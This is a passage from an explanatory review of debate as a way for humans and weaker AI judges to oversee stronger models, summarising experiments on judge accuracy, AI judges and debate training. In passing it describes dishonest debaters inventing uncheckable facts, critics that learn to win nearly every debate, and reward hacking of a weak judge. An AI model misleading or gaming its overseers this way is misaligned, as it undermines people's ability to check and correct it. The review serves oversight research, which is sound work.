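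Contracts are much less suitable, although Chen and colleagues use one as their main example. A contract is correct only if every clause is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) mention companies and governments that lost millions of dollars because of misplaced commas.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects a contract review against scattered random errors, but it doesn't make spot checks efficient. Suppose 21 people assess each of 1,000 clauses, giving 21,000 answers. Eleven wrong answers about the same clause can change the verdict, so the review is guaranteed to tolerate only ten. That makes *ε* about 0.05%, and the verifier would need 4,200 spot checks, while one person could assess every clause once with 1,000. Asking more people about each clause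 hardly changes the number of spot checks, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number of wrong answers needed to reverse a verdict.

Most real arguments combine redundant evidence with some points that have to be right. A social science study might cite dozens of papers to support a method, but the study is worthless if the researchers invented their data. Each essential premise adds 1 to *ρ*. With ten such premises and a majority of 66 out of 99 papers, *ρ* is about 13.9. If every level had this structure, a five-level debate might catch a lie only once in about 515,000 runs.

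Separate lines of argument can make a conclusion more tolerant of errors without making lies easier to find. In the earlier example, any one of three ten-step lines is enough to establish a claim, so the conclusion survives any two wrong answers. With only one line, it would survive none. But *ρ* is 10 in both cases. If the claim is false, each line must contain at least one false step, and a critic who checks a random step may still have only a 1/10 chance of finding one. The extra lines do help an honest claimant, who can concede a line if the judge would misread one of its steps and rely on the other two, without raising *ρ*.

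Mathematical proofs are usually too delicate for these protocols, since one invalid step can break the whole proof. Long proofs have survived errors because mathematicians could repair them, but a judge who sees only the faulty version cannot know that a repair exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most important questions will be either precise, like proofs, or based on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Debaters could then prove the precise parts in Lean and leave the rest to a protocol that requires stability. A true claim whose only known arguments are delicate and informal would still fail.

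An argument that looks redundant may not be, as with the safety studies that all rely on one theory. Suppose all 66 supporting papers used the same faulty instrument. If the judge can recognise the fault, her task is easier, because she will find it in any paper the critic picks. If she can't, she will accept all 66, and the calculated *ρ* of 3.9 will not reflect the fault. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocol.

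## Do human judges get more right after a debate?

In two recent experiments, people judged disputed claims somewhat more accurately after a debate than before it. In the later one, from October 2026, 41.3% of judges were right before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while advice from a single AI system did not improve accuracy. These figures are for whole questions, so we can infer little from them about how often judges err on single steps. Results are mixed when AI models replace human judges.

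### Early experiments with short stories

Most early experiments used questions about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, which are convenient because researchers can control how much of the text a judge sees. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the right answer and for a wrong one, and to choose short quotations as evidence. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question to pick an answer, with access to the whole story. The arguments did not help, and workers did best when they saw the quotations alone.

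The two arguments might have been unhelpful because neither answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added a counter-argument on each side. They also kept only the better half of 32 candidate judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 75% of the time with only the story and the quotations, 73% with the arguments added, and 72% with the counter-arguments added as well, but these differences could be due to chance.

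Later experiments hid the story from the judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a "blind" judge who sees only quotations that the debaters choose and the software verifies. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that such judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who knew the story, compared with 74% after talking to one person who knew it and argued for the wrong answer half the time (p = 0.04).

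Judges were right 78% of the time with AI debaters, about the same as with a single AI adviser (80%). The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as human debaters did, and about a third of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. A judge can therefore go wrong because the debaters never show her the evidence she needs.

Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the story from the judges and used AI debaters. Carro and colleagues report that debate substantially helped the human judges in that study, and that AI judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

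Debate thus often helped judges who could not read the story, but did not help those who could. Some of the benefit probably comes from learning what the story says rather than from weighing arguments better. The comparison with a single adviser also favours debate, because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to outperform, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

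### Judges with strong opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) chose COVID-19 as a topic on which people already had firm beliefs. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, then discussed each claim with AI systems for three rounds and judged it again. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated, arguing opposite sides and citing sources, while in the others one copy argued for a side chosen at random.

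| Judges | Discussion with | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Two debaters | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | One adviser | 227 | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | Two debaters | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | One adviser | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Across both groups, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Debate helped both groups equally, by about seven percentage points. Its advantage over a single adviser was large for mainstream judges, but for sceptics it was under five points and could be due to chance. The advantage differed because the single adviser misled mainstream judges and helped sceptics.

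A lone adviser did the most damage when it argued against a judge's correct answer. In those cases, judges kept the correct answer only 49% of the time, and mainstream judges only 40%. An opposing debater offers some protection. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with one adviser.

Judges were still overconfident after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to one adviser. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, only slightly worse than judges did after debates.

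The 68 participants produced 896 sessions, about 13 each. Some of the statistical tests treat every session as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### A study with one question per person

Carro and colleagues avoided that problem by having each participant judge a single debate. They recruited about 690 people online and reported 507 judgments after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft.

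A participant assigned to supersonic aircraft, for example, went through four stages:

1. She said whether she believed that people had ever built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound.
2. She chose between two statements about a narrower issue and rated her confidence. One statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest.
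3. She read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three rounds of up to 100 words per turn.
4. She chose between the statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

The general belief in the first stage makes one of the specific statements more plausible. Carro and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, and randomly removed responses where one group was too large. This keeps a debate from looking effective just because most judges already knew the answer. Participants were not supposed to look anything up. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts verify them.

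The study had five groups. For the last two groups in the table, the final answers are those given after the debate but before any discussion. The p-values are corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, then answered the same question again | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
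| Questioned a single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

These groups add up to 493 people, 14 fewer than the published total.

In the main debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. If people were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time (McNemar's test). Correcting for multiple tests raises this to 2.8%.

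The result looks a little stronger than it is, however, because 54 of the 92 people began with the wrong answer. More people could therefore switch to the right answer than away from it. If people had changed their minds regardless of the truth, we would expect 13 or 14 of the 23 who switched to end up right. The chance of 19 or more doing so would be about 1.4%. The final accuracy of 57.6% also has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it doesn't rule out guessing.

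The two discussion groups also read a debate and answered again before talking to anyone, so we can combine them with the main group to get a better estimate. Of these 324 people, 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. The gain is ten points instead of 16, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the final accuracy is clearly above 50%.

Most of the improvement in the main group came from people whose general belief was false. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right after the debate. Accuracy among people with a true general belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own after correction.

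### Confidence without accuracy

The 80 people who questioned a single adviser became more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Online research had a similar effect in the confirmation bias studies by Recchia and colleagues. In the main group, debate raised accuracy as well as confidence, which went from 58 to 68.

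The evidence that debate helps is stronger than the evidence that it is better than a single adviser. Final accuracy was 57.6% among the 92 people in the debate group and 48.8% among the 80 people with a single adviser, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The gains differ more clearly, partly because the debate group started lower.

Judges were somewhat more likely to be right when they were highly confident after a debate. Carro and colleagues pooled the main group with people from the discussion part of the study and found that 61% of all judgments were right. Among the 28% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85, three quarters were right. A protocol could act only on confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else, but a quarter of the verdicts it acted on would still be wrong.

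### Does the benefit carry over to related questions?

A debate would be more useful if it corrected the judge's general misconception as well as her answer to one question. To test whether debates do this, Carro and colleagues asked 89 people about a different issue after the debate. For example, someone who had read about American policy in the 1970s might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

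These participants were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues take the closeness of this figure to the main group's 57.6% as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could carry over fully or hardly at all.

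### Votes and discussions

The highest accuracy among human judges came from voting. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards, rather than running a separate voting experiment. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. When votes were weighted in proportion to each person's confidence, the number rose from 33 (45.8%) to 47 (65.3%). Both gains had a corrected p-value of 0.028.

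Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer for only two more groups than a simple majority did, so we can't tell whether it helps. The simple majority's accuracy is close to the 62.8% we would expect from three judges who vote independently and are each right 58.6% of the time.

The remaining errors were concentrated in groups that shared a false belief. With weighted votes, groups in which most people held the true general belief were right 86% of the time, compared with only 44% for the other groups.

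Discussion did not make participants more accurate. They met in online chat rooms of two to four people for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Seven of the 127 switched from right to wrong during the discussion and six switched from wrong to right, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could be due to chance.

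Language models changed their answers more readily. As in the seven-member panels described earlier, outvoted members of panels with three copies of one model changed right answers more often (25.8%) than wrong ones (17.7%).

Low confidence doesn't explain why the members who were right gave way. In one analysis, outvoted members with true beliefs were more confident than those with false beliefs. They still gave way more often (29% against 21%), although this difference was not significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, or that models hold more firmly to false beliefs they have been instructed to adopt. In diverse panels of three, the pattern again reversed, and members with true beliefs gave way less often (18.7% against 25.8%).

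### How many votes would 95% accuracy take?

If judges are independent and each is right 57.6% of the time, a majority vote needs about 115 judges to be right 95% of the time. On average, 66 of the 115 would be right, with a standard deviation of 5.3. A majority is more than 57.5 votes, which is about 1.65 standard deviations below the average, and a normal distribution exceeds that point 95% of the time.

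The number of votes needed is sensitive to small changes in accuracy. At the combined groups' accuracy of 58.6%, 89 votes would be enough. The main group's margin of error extends from below 50%, where no number of votes would be enough, to about 68%, where roughly 20 would. Sessions in the study by Rahman and colleagues lasted about 11 minutes, so 115 judgments on a single yes-or-no question would take about 21 hours.

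The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be right on every question. If all 115 voters were like the people who began with a false general belief, each would be right 44% of the time, and the majority would be right about 12% of the time.

### What do these results reveal about single steps?

In these experiments, people read a whole exchange and chose the more convincing side. No rule made the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small step, so an accuracy of 57.6% doesn't mean that judges misjudge 42% of steps.

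Judges can have the same accuracy with very different error rates per step. Suppose a judge must get five steps right to reach the right verdict. If she has an independent 10% chance of error on each step, she reaches the right verdict 59% of the time. If the verdict depends on a single step, the same accuracy implies an error rate of 41%. She may also judge every step sensibly and still reach the wrong verdict because one debater invented a fact that she couldn't check.

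In the debate about supersonic flight, for example, one debater wrote that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody had developed an aircraft that could reliably reach supersonic speeds for commercial use. A protocol like halving would narrow the dispute until the judge had to decide only whether Concorde had carried paying passengers, which she could look up in a minute. The participants could neither narrow the question nor look anything up. Judges might therefore do considerably better with a protocol that leads to a step they can check.

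They might also do worse in a real debate with a dishonest opponent. The debaters did not know the judges' beliefs, and nobody had trained them to win against these judges. As in the panel experiments, they defended fixed statements instead of looking for the judges' blind spots. Ought's film-review experiment tested single steps more directly, but it had no debaters who could respond to each other over several rounds.

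### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate led to more accurate verdicts than a single adviser on all nine tasks. Debate clearly improved on the judge's unaided answers only when the judge could not see a relevant article. On other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, it helped a little or not at all. Judges who could read the article themselves did better than those who only saw a debate about it.

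Carro and colleagues gave their debates to eight AI judges as well as to people. The table shows the results for models that were not instructed to hold any beliefs.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
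| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so debate could improve their accuracy only slightly. The three small models were much more accurate when the argument for the true statement came first.

Carro and colleagues gave half of the AI judges a true general belief and half a false one, as on the panels. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, but did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's overall. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while people with false beliefs had improved from 20% to 44%. At least for this model, an instruction to believe something is a poor substitute for a person's actual belief.

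In the COVID-19 study, AI judges assigned human-like backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without such backgrounds. AI judges can therefore be more or less accurate than the people they stand in for, depending on the model and its instructions.

### When does a critic help an AI judge?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge with access to the problem and the solution then decided whether the solution was correct.

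They measured performance with *macro-F1*, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. On one set of puzzles, a judge who approved every solution would be right 61% of the time but score only 0.38.

Compared with a single adviser, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, false passes fell by 7 to 10 points while false rejections hardly changed. The drop in false passes is encouraging because human judges also tend to be too lenient. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them, but Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs.

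*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, added mathematics and found gains in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. One of the five was a gain only in comparison with hearing from a single adviser. When gpt-oss-20B judged mathematics, it scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after hearing from one adviser, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate here merely avoided the harm done by the adviser's arguments. Further rounds of rebuttal made no clear difference for the more capable models, so a solution and one critique were enough for them.

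Elasky and colleagues also think the judges probably accepted much of what the critic wrote without properly checking it. On the programming problems, one of the judges that benefited scored 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong.

In the online discussion, a commenter objected that this was not really adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree with the solution. Elasky and colleagues accepted this. Their results therefore show what an honest second opinion can do, but are weaker evidence about the effect of a critic with a reason to mislead.

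Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, went further and removed the contest between the models. They selected expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and at least one was right. Weaker AI judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, and 62.1% of the time when the models could instead look for the source of their disagreement and change their positions. Like the second-opinion format, this method depends on models that are trying to find the truth.

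### Training AI systems with debates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most experiments only test AI systems that are already trained. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported that training models to win debates made an AI judge about four percentage points more accurate. Training single advisers to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

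Two studies from 2026 trained models on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report that in the other study, by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate but the judge's rulings became less reliable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had better results for the judge's reliability.

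Kenton and colleagues trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone. In one version of the training, the judge received only the solution, and in the other it also received a critique by a second copy of the model. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

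Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, as training continued without a critic, the judge's rulings matched the correct answers less and less, and the solutions became less accurate. With a critic, both stayed accurate for much longer. Developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that remains reliable if they train for too long.

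A weaker judge became unreliable sooner, but another round of debate made up for this. The good results also depended on restricting the critic. In preliminary runs without the restrictions, the critic soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce an unreliable judge unless developers take steps to prevent it.
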